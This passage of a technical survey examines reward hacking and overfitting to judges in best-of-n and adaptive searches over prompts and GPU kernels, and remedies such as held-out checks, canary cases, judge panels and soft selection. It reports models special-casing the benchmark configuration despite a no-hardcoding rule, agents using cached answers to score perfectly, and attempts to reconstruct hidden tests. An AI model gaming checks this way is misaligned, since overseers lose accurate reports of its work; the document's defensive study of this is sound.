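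The best horizontal axis depends on the question. Plotting by round helps locate a harmful edit, while plotting by judge calls helps compare methods that have used the same number of calls. KL divergence puts best-of-n and trained models on the same axis, but it is often unavailable for hosted models and can keep growing after a search has stalled.

A rising proxy curve is weak evidence of progress. In a (1+1) loop, the incumbent's recorded score can't fall, because the loop discards every candidate that scores lower, so noise alone can make the curve rise. The independent curve can still fall, provided nobody uses it to choose candidates.

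Wahi defines the gap between the curves as the average proxy score minus average true quality, which makes sense only if both use the same scale. A judge that scores too high produces a gap before the search begins, so the gap's change during the search is more informative than its size. But the gap can also grow while the output improves, as when the proxy score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Reporting both curves is therefore better than reporting the gap alone.

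The clearest sign of overfitting is a step where the proxy score rises and quality falls. As Wahi notes, checking for such steps misses exploits that were present from the start and exploits that raise the score without changing quality. The prompt that copied vocabulary the judge scored highly is an example of the second kind, because the agent's precision stayed flat.

### The hacking threshold and four possible curves

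Khalaf and colleagues analyse selection methods with one adjustable setting, such as n in best-of-n, where raising the setting increases both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the original generator. *Reward hacking* occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, average true quality is always lower than at that value. They define the *hacking threshold* as the largest value for which this holds. Their calculations treat the threshold as the peak of the quality curve. Taken literally, the definition doesn't identify the peak, because if quality keeps falling, every later value also qualifies.

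The shape of the curve depends on how true quality changes with proxy rank, the fraction of the generator's ordinary outputs that score no higher. Khalaf and colleagues derive four cases from the slope of true quality at the two ends of the ranking:

| Quality as selection gets stronger | Slope at the lowest ranks | Slope at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Improves throughout | Rising or flat | Rising or flat |
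| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Rising | Falling |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Falling | Rising |
| Declines from the start | Falling or flat | Falling or flat |

A short derivation for best-of-n shows where these conditions come from. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u. The selected output has rank density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and integrating by parts shows that average quality changes with n at the rate

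∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ · ln(1/u) du.

This adds up the slope of true quality over all ranks, with the most weight at u = e^(−1/n). That rank is 0.37 for n = 1, 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. So with 100 samples, drawing a few more helps mainly if the proxy score still tracks true quality among roughly the top 1% of outputs.

The formula also shows that the condition on the lowest ranks applies to values of n close to 0, which no real search uses. Suppose true quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of ranks and then falls steadily to 0 over the rest. Average quality is 0.50 at n = 1 and 0.37 at n = 2, so anyone running the search would see only a decline, not the rise and then fall predicted in the table.

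Khalaf and colleagues state that the quality curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality. For best-of-n, this holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.1 and 0.9 and above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. The average quality of best-of-n is then 0.82 at n = 2, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.99 at n = 500. This pattern could occur if a judge overrates one kind of bad output but gives its very highest scores only to excellent ones. Quality may therefore never fall during a search, and if it does fall, it may later recover.

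Their experiments used small reward models as proxies and a larger one as the gold standard, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score showed the familiar peak and decline as selection grew stronger. When stronger selection on a proxy lowered the gold score throughout, the best setting was no selection.

None of this gives a general rule for adaptive search. An ideal search that exactly reproduces best-of-2 in each round follows the best-of-n curve, but faster. A search that edits an incumbent can stall, jump to a different kind of candidate, or run into several of the judge's blind spots in turn, so its quality curve can change direction repeatedly.

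### Tracing a loss to one edit

Gallego's GPU searches show how the record of a search can narrow a failure to a single change. For three of the failed runs, Gallego plotted the measured and held-out scores of successive incumbents relative to the starting kernel. The search had no access to the held-out scores. The two curves moved together until one edit entered the incumbent. After that, the measured score kept rising while the held-out score fell below its starting level or the kernel gave wrong results.

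Such an edit is easy to find from the record of a run. Each new incumbent in a (1+1) loop replaces one predecessor, so the incumbents form a single line from the starting program to the winner. An investigator can run them on the held-out configuration, find the first that does worse than its predecessor, and compare the code of the two. If the loss persists once it appears, a binary search finds the edit in about four runs for a line of 15 incumbents.

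Opus 4.7 made one such edit in a search on *sumcheck*, a cryptographic calculation that multiplies entries from several tables and adds up the products. All the measured configurations used two tables. In round 4, Opus added a fast path for two tables, which it called "the benchmark case" in its note, and left general code to handle any other number of tables. The final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, which used three tables.

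The held-out configuration also used a different prime number for its arithmetic, so the slowdown could have had another cause. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus didn't write a special path for two tables, yet the winning kernel still ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out configuration. Further tests traced that loss to the arithmetic. The kernel was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the original with the measured prime, but only 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with the held-out one. The special path in the first run may therefore explain only part of that run's slowdown. Changing one setting at a time, or undoing the suspect edit in the final kernel, would separate the causes.

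Some damaging edits seem harmless even to an investigator who knows where to look. In the polynomial task from the previous section, tracing the sequence of incumbents leads to the shared subroutine that Opus rewrote, but the new code has no branch that depends on the configuration. The damage shows up only when the kernel runs in the held-out mode, where many copies of the subroutine use up the fast registers.

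Gallego recommends a text search for conditions that test configuration values, because it takes almost no effort and finds every explicit special case. But the search would miss the rewritten subroutine, and it also flags harmless code. On a hashing task, for example, Opus wrote and tuned separate code for each of the three announced sizes, and the kernel kept a 6% gain on the held-out size.

The sequence of incumbents shows when code entered, but the idea behind it may have come from a rejected attempt, because each request in these searches also contained the previous attempt, even if the loop had rejected it. With crossover, each candidate has two parents, so the investigator has to follow a tree. The cross-entropy method has no parents, so the useful record is the fitted distribution from each round, with a few samples from it for independent scoring.

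### The gap between training and held-out scores

Wahi turns the basic plot into an automatic warning for prompt searches. The system first runs every case with the original prompt, then splits the cases once into training and held-out sets with about the same pass rate. The models that diagnose failures and write edits receive only training cases. After each round, the system records the overall held-out pass rate, but not which held-out cases failed. It warns if the training pass rate rose and the held-out rate did not.

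Most of these held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the held-out rate by 12 to 25 points. A simple calculation shows how little the warning then means. Suppose a useful rewrite gives each case a 10% chance of changing from fail to pass and a 5% chance of changing from pass to fail, for a real gain of five points. A useless rewrite has a 5% chance of each change. If the training rate has risen, the warning appears with these probabilities:

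| Held-out cases | Useful rewrite | Useless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 84% |
| 8 | 56% | 75% |
| 100 | 12% | 56% |

With eight held-out cases, the warning appears for more than half of the useful rewrites. Even with 100, it misses almost half of the useless ones, because a useless rewrite's held-out rate is nearly as likely to rise by chance as to fall. Comparing the current version with the original prompt instead of the previous round would help, since real gains build up over several rounds. The rule also fails once every held-out case passes, because the held-out rate can't rise any further and every later training gain triggers a warning.

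Wahi calls the held-out score from such small sets "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement" and uses no held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases. The log of 13 automatic rejections and reversals has no category for the overfitting warning, so it can't be used to estimate how often the warning was right.

The held-out set also uses part of the token budget. In the 100-case run described earlier, evaluation used about 45 million tokens. If all cases used similar amounts, the 19 held-out cases accounted for about 8.5 million, and the optimizer couldn't learn from any of them.

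A held-out curve can stay flat without overfitting, as it did for the wave-equation kernel, which had no room to run faster on the held-out grid. The held-out test must also measure what the search was trying to improve. Eight of the nine kernels that Gallego classed as specialised gave correct results on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone.

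Scores on individual training cases can give an earlier hint of overfitting, without held-out data. Opus's winner on a magnetism simulation ran at 0.96 times the original speed on both larger measured grids. Its overall score, a geometric mean, still rose by 13%, which implies the smallest grid ran about 1.57 times as fast. This uneven gain suggests specialisation, although a real improvement can also help small inputs more than large ones.

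### Why new cases need a new judge

A judge's systematic error raises scores on training and new cases alike, so comparing the two sets can't reveal it, no matter how many new cases are used.

Scoring both sets with both judges can separate the two kinds of overfitting. Suppose the pass rates are:

| Cases | Judge used in the search | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 66% |
| New | 74% | 60% |

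Under either judge, the score is 6 points lower on new cases than on training cases, which is overfitting to the training cases. The independent judge also scores the prompt 14 points lower than the search judge does on both sets. If the independent judge is accurate, that gap is the search judge's error, and scoring the original prompt in the same way would show how much of it the search added.

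An independent judge reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the judge used for selection. Suppose both judges have Gaussian errors of the same size, unrelated to true quality, with a correlation of 0.8. If selection raises the first judge's average error by 10 points, it raises the second's by 8, so the visible disagreement is only 2 points. Wahi warns that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing. Judges can also disagree when there is no overfitting. In the image searches, a judge of visual appeal and a judge of prompt matching disagreed because they measured different things.

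Checking a judge on ordinary outputs can miss the errors that a search exploits. In Wahi's five-output example, the judge's average error is 0.05 on outputs from the original generator, but 0.79 on the outputs returned after eight rounds of the ideal adaptive search. The worst exploit makes up only one in 200 ordinary outputs, so it barely affects the average error on them. A second judge or a human reviewer should therefore score outputs that the search selected. Reviewing a few outputs from early, middle and late incumbents takes much less time than reviewing every candidate.

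### Shrinking variety and growing distance

Loss of variety in the elite set is easy to measure for vectors, and for text or images it takes only a similarity measure. Loss of variety shows that the search is converging, but not whether it has found a good candidate. For example, the bit-string search in the section on the cross-entropy method lost all variety after three rounds because it had found the right answer.

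Variety may also change too little to reveal overfitting. Between rounds 3 and 5 of the five-output example, average true quality fell from 0.68 to 0.49, while the chance that two draws from the proposal distribution match rose only from 39% to 43%. The pool stayed about as varied because the search was replacing one common output with another. By round 8 the chance of a match had reached 60%, but quality had already fallen to 0.18.

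A (1+1) loop has no elite set, but a run of similar scores can serve as a rough substitute. Gallego's harness checked whether the last three correct kernels had all scored within 15% of the incumbent without beating it. If so, it prompted the model to try a structurally different approach instead of making more small edits. The check detects a stuck search, whether or not the search has overfitted.

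Distance from the original generator is a poor alarm too. Another part of Wahi's five-output example models prompt optimisation as a limited shift of all five probabilities along one direction. True quality starts at 0.31. With the judge that overrates rare outputs, the highest-scoring shift raises true quality to 0.60. With the judge that overrates the common, worthless output, the highest-scoring shift goes the other way and lowers true quality to 0.04. The distributions that Wahi specifies give a distance of 1.22 nats for the helpful shift and 0.44 for the harmful one, so an alarm set at 1 nat would stop only the helpful search.

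The number of edited words in a prompt is easy to count but is an even less reliable measure. A single added line can change most of a model's answers, while a long addition may change hardly any. Wahi suggests running the new prompt on a separate set of inputs to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. This requires extra outputs but no judge. It shows only that behaviour changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change was good.

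### Sudden jumps and repeated measurements

A sudden jump in the proxy score is the easiest signal to collect, because the search already records the score. Some of the exploits in earlier sections caused large jumps, including the scheduling program that left out almost every transaction. But when Wahi's optimizer replaced the prompt with a placeholder, the judge's mean error improved only from 0.96 to 0.92, a change too small for any reasonable jump detector to flag.

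Gallego's cryptography results allow a rough test of whether large gains are more likely to fail on held-out configurations. Of the 14 winning kernels that were at least five times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, four (29%) failed to carry over. Of the 18 with smaller gains, five (28%) failed, so the size of the gain did not help predict failure. These are total gains over a whole run, not jumps between rounds. Some of the largest were real, so a jump is a good reason to inspect an edit but not to reject it. For example, GPT-5.5's kernel for a lookup task was 46 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and still 27 times as fast on the held-out one.

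If a score falls on re-evaluation, the first measurement was lucky. Gallego measured the scores of four starting kernels eight times each. The standard deviation was between 0.1% and 0.6% of the average score for three of them, and about 10% for the fourth, which ran in a millisecond or less. A win that barely cleared the 5% threshold could easily have been noise on the fourth task, but almost certainly wasn't on the other three.

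Re-evaluation uses one more judge call per candidate, or a few if the noise is large, and it can't reveal errors that the judge repeats on every call.

### Canary cases

A *canary case* is a test that no candidate can pass legitimately, so a pass signals that something is wrong. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, through the faulty case that exposed the cached answers in the contract suite. That case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would produce. Wahi then began planting one such case in each suite.

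Without a canary, a perfect score can look like an ordinary improvement. Agents scored 100% in all six suites where they had access to cached results. Without that access, they scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The 88.9% came from a suite of nine cases, so a perfect score there meant passing only one more case than without the cached results.

Wahi triggers an audit when an agent scores 100% on the suite. Watching the canary directly would be more sensitive, since an agent that had found only some of the reference answers might pass the canary and still fail other cases.

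Passing a canary doesn't prove cheating. Wahi lists coincidence, an ambiguous case and an unrelated bug in the evaluator as other possible causes. An agent that is cheating can also avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose. And a canary designed to catch leaked answers may miss an agent that pads its reasons with words that raise the judge's score.

Wahi recommends reporting canaries separately, because an intentionally wrong answer would distort the quality score. They should also stay out of the feedback. If the feedback showed that the agent had failed to report the full stop, an optimizer might add a rule to report every full stop. That rule would make the prompt worse and cause the canary to falsely indicate that answers had leaked.

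### When the monitor becomes part of the search

A held-out score is no longer independent once it influences which version is kept. Choosing the version with the best held-out score is a form of best-of-n. Suppose ten versions of a prompt all have a true pass rate of 70%, and their results on eight held-out cases are independent. The highest of the ten measured rates averages 92%. With 100 held-out cases, it averages about 77%. Real versions of a prompt tend to pass and fail the same cases, which makes the inflation smaller.

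Stopping a run at the first warning has a similar effect, because performance on the held-out cases then determines which version is final. Stopping once in a ten-round run reveals little about those cases, since it only picks one of ten stopping points. But developers who restart after every warning, change the instructions and check the same cases again are running a larger search in which they write the proposals. Wahi points out that even a single overall score can leak information if it repeatedly affects selection or stopping.

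Wahi's loop avoids this by stopping when the training pass rate hasn't improved for three rounds, and it only records the held-out rate. That keeps the held-out cases independent, but true quality can start falling long before the training score levels off and the search stops. Using an independent measure to set the stopping point, as Khalaf and colleagues do for best-of-n, can catch the decline earlier. An unbiased estimate of the result then requires another set of cases that nobody has used to choose, stop or restart anything. If an independent judge helped set the stopping point, the final test also needs a different judge.

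## Ways to limit overfitting to the judge

A remedy for overfitting can change how a search proposes, selects or scores candidates, or it can add a check before anyone accepts the result. Researchers have tested most selection remedies only with best-of-n, where the proposal distribution stays fixed. Those results may not carry over to an adaptive search, which can gradually find candidates that get around a fixed penalty or panel of judges.

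### Limits on distance and limits on edits

One way to restrict proposals is to limit their KL divergence from the original generator. By Wahi's bound, introduced earlier, a divergence of d nats changes the judge's average error (proxy score minus true quality) by at most M√(d/2), where M is the difference between the highest and lowest values of that error.

The proof uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The average of a quantity with range M differs between the two distributions by at most M times this distance, and Pinsker's inequality shows that the distance is at most √(d/2).

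The bound depends only on the two distributions, so it covers adaptive search as well as best-of-n. But a useful guarantee requires a very tight limit. In Wahi's five-output example, the judge's errors run from −0.1 to 0.9, so M is 1. To guarantee that the average error changes by less than 0.1, the limit must be 0.02 nats, but just taking the better of two draws moves the distribution by 0.14 nats. Yet true quality peaks at about best-of-8, which is 1.11 nats from the original distribution. At that point the average error has risen by only about 0.10, although the bound allows a rise of 0.75.

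The search also has to measure each round's distance from the original distribution, not from the previous round's. If each round's distribution may instead move 0.02 nats from the previous one, each round can add 0.1M to the average error, and ten rounds can add M.

When a hosted model doesn't provide the probabilities needed to measure KL divergence, a prompt search can instead limit the number of edits, the number of added examples or the length of the prompt, as Wahi's production system did. These limits don't bound the change in behaviour, since an instruction as short as "approve every clause" could change almost every answer. Wahi also points out that one edit can replace a large block of text and that many small edits can add up over a run. Wahi therefore recommends tracking the prompt's total length, its cumulative change and any text it has copied from test cases.

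An edit limit can, however, bound overfitting to the test cases. Suppose a search may add at most 20 tokens to the end of a fixed prompt, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are then about 50,000²⁰ possible prompts, and this set is fixed before we draw the test cases, so the counting argument behind Gallego's leakage bound applies however the search chooses its edits. With about 11,000 test cases, there is a 95% chance that no possible prompt has an average score on them that is more than a tenth of the score range above its average over all cases. The judge's systematic errors affect both averages, so the bound doesn't limit them.

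### Soft selection and how to tune it

*Soft best-of-n* draws and scores n candidates as usual, but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It picks candidate i, with score sᵢ, with probability

exp(λsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ).

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5, candidates scoring 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 have a 59%, 36% and 5% chance of being chosen. An overrated candidate with the top score is therefore chosen less often than under best-of-n.

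Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for choosing n or λ. It needs a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a more trustworthy score, for example from a judge that is too slow to use in every search. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert each proxy score to its rank u, from 0 to 1.
2. Use the trusted scores to estimate how average true quality would change if n or λ increased slightly.
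3. Find the setting at which this change is zero.

For best-of-n, the condition in step 3 is

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is again the average true quality at rank u. The left side is the rate of change derived in the previous section, rewritten so that it uses r(u) instead of its slope. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true quality have zero covariance among the selected outputs. A solution can also be a minimum, so anyone using the procedure should check the quality on both sides.

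In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except in the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher average quality than best-of-n. With trained reward models as judges, tuned soft selection reached the peak of the quality curve and avoided the decline after it.

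Most of this benefit may come from stopping at the right strength, which ordinary best-of-n can also do with a well-chosen n. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches a distribution that multiplies each output's original probability by exp(λs) and rescales them to sum to 1. Wahi calculates that true quality under this distribution peaks at 0.666 in the five-output example, slightly below the 0.680 that ordinary best-of-n reaches with the best n.

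The tuning sample also needs enough high-scoring outputs. With n = 100, about 63% of selected outputs come from the top 1% of ranks. A sample of 1,000 outputs has only ten in that range, so a few mistakes in their trusted scores could change the recommended setting considerably.

Khalaf and colleagues tested only independent sampling. In an adaptive search, soft selection accumulates across rounds. If each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(λs), t rounds have the same effect as one round at tλ. With λ = 2 in the five-output example, true quality rises to 0.67 after three rounds but falls to 0.40 after ten. A λ tuned for a single round can therefore be much too strong for a long search. The ranks in the tuning sample also become outdated once the proposal distribution changes.

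### A robot-control test

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot. A model controls the robot's arm using camera images and written instructions, and proposes 75 short sequences of movements at each decision. A physics simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a scoring rule combines predicted safety with progress on the task. Khattar and colleagues added errors to these predictions but did not change the environment in which the robot acted.

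They ran 60 tasks ten times each for every setting. The table compares best-of-75 with one soft setting for each type of error:

| Error in the predictions | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Runs with violations, best-of-75 | Runs with violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
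| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%.

With noisy positions, soft selection gained only eight safe completions in 600 runs, which could easily be chance. The gains of more than four points are also somewhat uncertain, because Khattar and colleagues tried four soft settings on the same runs and highlighted a different one for each error type. Best-of-75 with an accurate simulator completed 49.8% of runs safely, less than soft selection did with either of the faulty arm models. This could also be chance, but the scoring rule covers only the next five control steps, so it may be an imperfect guide to finishing the task even with accurate predictions.

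Soft selection can't identify an unsafe movement that the simulator predicts to be safe. Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions with noisy positions and excluded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe selections still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had predicted that these movements were safe, so no filter based only on its predictions could have removed them.

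Adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks. But across 57 tasks not used to fit the weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and results got worse when it responded too weakly. All these tests sampled movements independently from an unchanged controller.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

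Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the judge's score when an output is unlike the generator's usual ones. They expect a learned judge to be less reliable on such outputs. The method works as follows:

1. Sample typical outputs from the generator and pass them through the judge, recording the activations in one of its layers.
2. Train a second network to predict those activations.
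3. For each new candidate, compute the squared prediction error α. A large error suggests that the candidate is unfamiliar.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of s − λα, where s is the judge's score.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 answers per question. They trained the second network only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

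| Benchmark | Judge's score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, selecting by familiarity alone worked better than selecting by both familiarity and the judge's score.

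The penalty may help partly by favouring answers that the grading program can read, since typical answers follow the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the judge ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000, although the answer ignored that format. Adding the penalty moved it to 996th place.

The method depends on the second network predicting activations well for familiar outputs and poorly for unfamiliar ones. Larger versions roughly halved the training error but were less useful for selection. They reached 78.4% and 80.2% accuracy at 512 samples, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller versions. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also learned to predict activations for unfamiliar outputs.

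This remedy doesn't work with a true black-box judge, because it needs the judge's internal activations. Yu and colleagues tested it only with best-of-n. An adaptive search moves away from the generator's usual outputs by design, so the penalty could reject real improvements as well as exploits. If the search used the penalised score in every round, it could also settle on outputs that look familiar but are overrated.

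### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

v = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ).

A panel of J judges with pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above two.

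As with a second judge, disagreement within the panel reveals only errors that the judges don't share. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal them. For example, if all the judges score long answers highly, those answers may be better or the judges may share a bias toward length, and only a measure of quality from outside the panel can show which is true.

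They also limit how much selection can exploit the panel. If errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the selected candidate's expected error is at most

√(2v log K)

for K candidates. For σ = 1 and K = 32, the limit is 2.63 with one judge, 2.08 with four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.32 with four independent judges. Raising K from 32 to 256 brings the limit for the correlated panel back to 2.63, so searching eight times as many candidates cancels the benefit of the extra judges.

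The same limit applies to adaptive search if the assumption about errors holds after every round, meaning that the next candidate's error must still average zero or less whatever the earlier scores were. The main way adaptive search overfits violates this assumption. Once an incumbent prompt contains wording that the whole panel overrates, later prompts inherit it and their errors average more than zero. The guarantee stops applying when the search starts to exploit the panel.

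Afrin and Shihab tested panels of judges on up to 32 independent answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions. A panel of five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting judges by their errors gave no clear improvement over a plain average. With the plain average, the panel selected a correct answer for 10% of the questions, although about 37% had one among their 32 candidates.

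When judges use different scales, their scores need converting before they can be combined. In the image searches described earlier, for example, Ma and colleagues averaged each image's ranks from three judges.

There is some evidence that adaptive optimisation can overfit to a panel of judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined scores of several evaluators. Accuracy on GSM8K first improved, then fell while the panel's score continued to rise. The same happened with a single evaluator, although the panel's score followed a smoother curve. This experiment updated the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about searches that leave the weights fixed.

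### Hiding the scoring code

Program searches often run in an environment that contains the scoring code. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tested whether hiding this code reduces overfitting. It compared three search setups on signal-processing tasks, with three runs for each setup and level of access. Letting the search read the code raised the score on the original test cases by an average of 0.093, but the advantage fell to 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. Hiding the code therefore made the score more reliable, but the results don't indicate that it produced better programs.

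On a circle-packing problem, access to the evaluator's code changed the score by less than 1%. The evaluator scores a single specified arrangement, so its code contains no sample of cases to fit.

Error messages can also reveal information about a hidden evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs of adaptive program search and found that 120 of 131 failed evaluations exposed the location of the evaluator's file. No program used that location. Removing file locations from error messages would prevent this leak without hiding useful information about the program's mistakes. Three analyses written during the searches included attempts to reconstruct the hidden test cases, either from the returned scores or by guessing how a program had generated them. One run reported success, but only 1.1% of its values matched, about what chance would produce.

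### Held-out acceptance checks

A search can also require its winner to pass a held-out check. Gallego draws several rules for such checks from the adaptive searches over GPU kernels. The most important is to choose held-out settings that a model can't easily guess and keep them out of the task description.

The held-out prime in the Kyber task was easy to guess because published cryptographic standards use only a few, including 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A program can contain a separate branch for each. Gallego suggests testing an unusual input size instead, since there are many possible sizes and a program with a few such branches is unlikely to cover the one chosen. In the simulations of magnetism and fluid flow, held-out grid widths of 1536 and 192 exposed kernels that had special code for powers of two.

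Testing on unusual sizes doesn't expose every kind of overfitting, because a program can treat whole ranges of sizes differently or rely on typical data. Gallego therefore also recommends changing the data's distribution and running shared code under heavier loads.

The check should measure performance relative to the starting program as well as correctness, since most of the specialised kernels were correct but slow. Gallego also recommends reporting why each winner failed, because a failure rate alone doesn't show whether the winners overfitted or the test left no room for improvement.

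Rules in the task description are a weak substitute for such a test. The sumcheck task prohibited hardcoding configuration values. Opus 4.7 followed the wording of this rule by having the kernel read the number of tables at runtime, but added a fast branch for the value used in the benchmark.

Gallego derived these recommendations from failures in adaptive searches, and only one of them, removing disclosed settings, was tested in a controlled experiment. A check after the search can reject an overfitted winner but doesn't help the search find a better one.

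Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated guide for AlphaEvolve users, gives some similar advice. It recommends testing winners on held-out data after the search and putting the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see. But it doesn't discuss whether a model could guess the held-out settings. If programs keep violating a constraint, it suggests stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. Gallego's sumcheck example gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough.

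The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which make a program's score repeatable but keep the random test inputs the same in every round, so a program can fit them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's activations. It dealt with noise differently, by averaging over several seeds in each evaluation. The team would typically run a small search, work out why held-out results lagged behind the optimised scores, then fix the problem before starting a larger search. This can catch a faulty evaluator early, but a final test then needs data that hasn't influenced those fixes.

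Google's advice on partial credit differs more clearly from Gallego's strict acceptance checks. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a program that passes four out of five tests a score of 0.8, and turning hard constraints into penalties that shrink as a program comes closer to meeting the constraints. This gives the search more guidance, but if a penalty is too small, a program can score higher by violating a constraint, as in the earlier graph example. The reward-hacking guide therefore recommends much larger penalties. A system can also use partial credit during the search and still reject any final program that violates a constraint. Neither Google page reports an experiment testing its advice.

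### Checks that a judge cannot override

Some acceptance rules don't need a judge. Google's guide recommends four mechanical checks:

- Parse the program and reject it if it calls forbidden functions, such as those that give access to the operating system.
- Confirm that code outside the section open to editing hasn't changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Flag evaluations that finish suspiciously fast, which may mean that the program contains a stored answer.

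Each check covers a narrow class of exploits. Running a program twice can reveal that it relies on lucky random numbers, but it won't catch exploits that repeat exactly, such as the false network data in Oved and colleagues' broadcast task.

Wahi's production system, PROCTOR, surrounds its language-model judge with five layers of fixed rules. These rules can reject a proposed prompt edit even if a language model has approved it, and the system can reverse an accepted edit if later tests show a regression. A rule requiring a rating in every response would have rejected the earlier edit that replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder.

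Wahi used these checks in an adaptive loop. The log of 13 rejections and reversals shows that the checks sometimes blocked or undid the optimizer's edits, but not how many bad edits passed. For example, a rubric that made the judge give every program a 3 would still pass a check for missing ratings.
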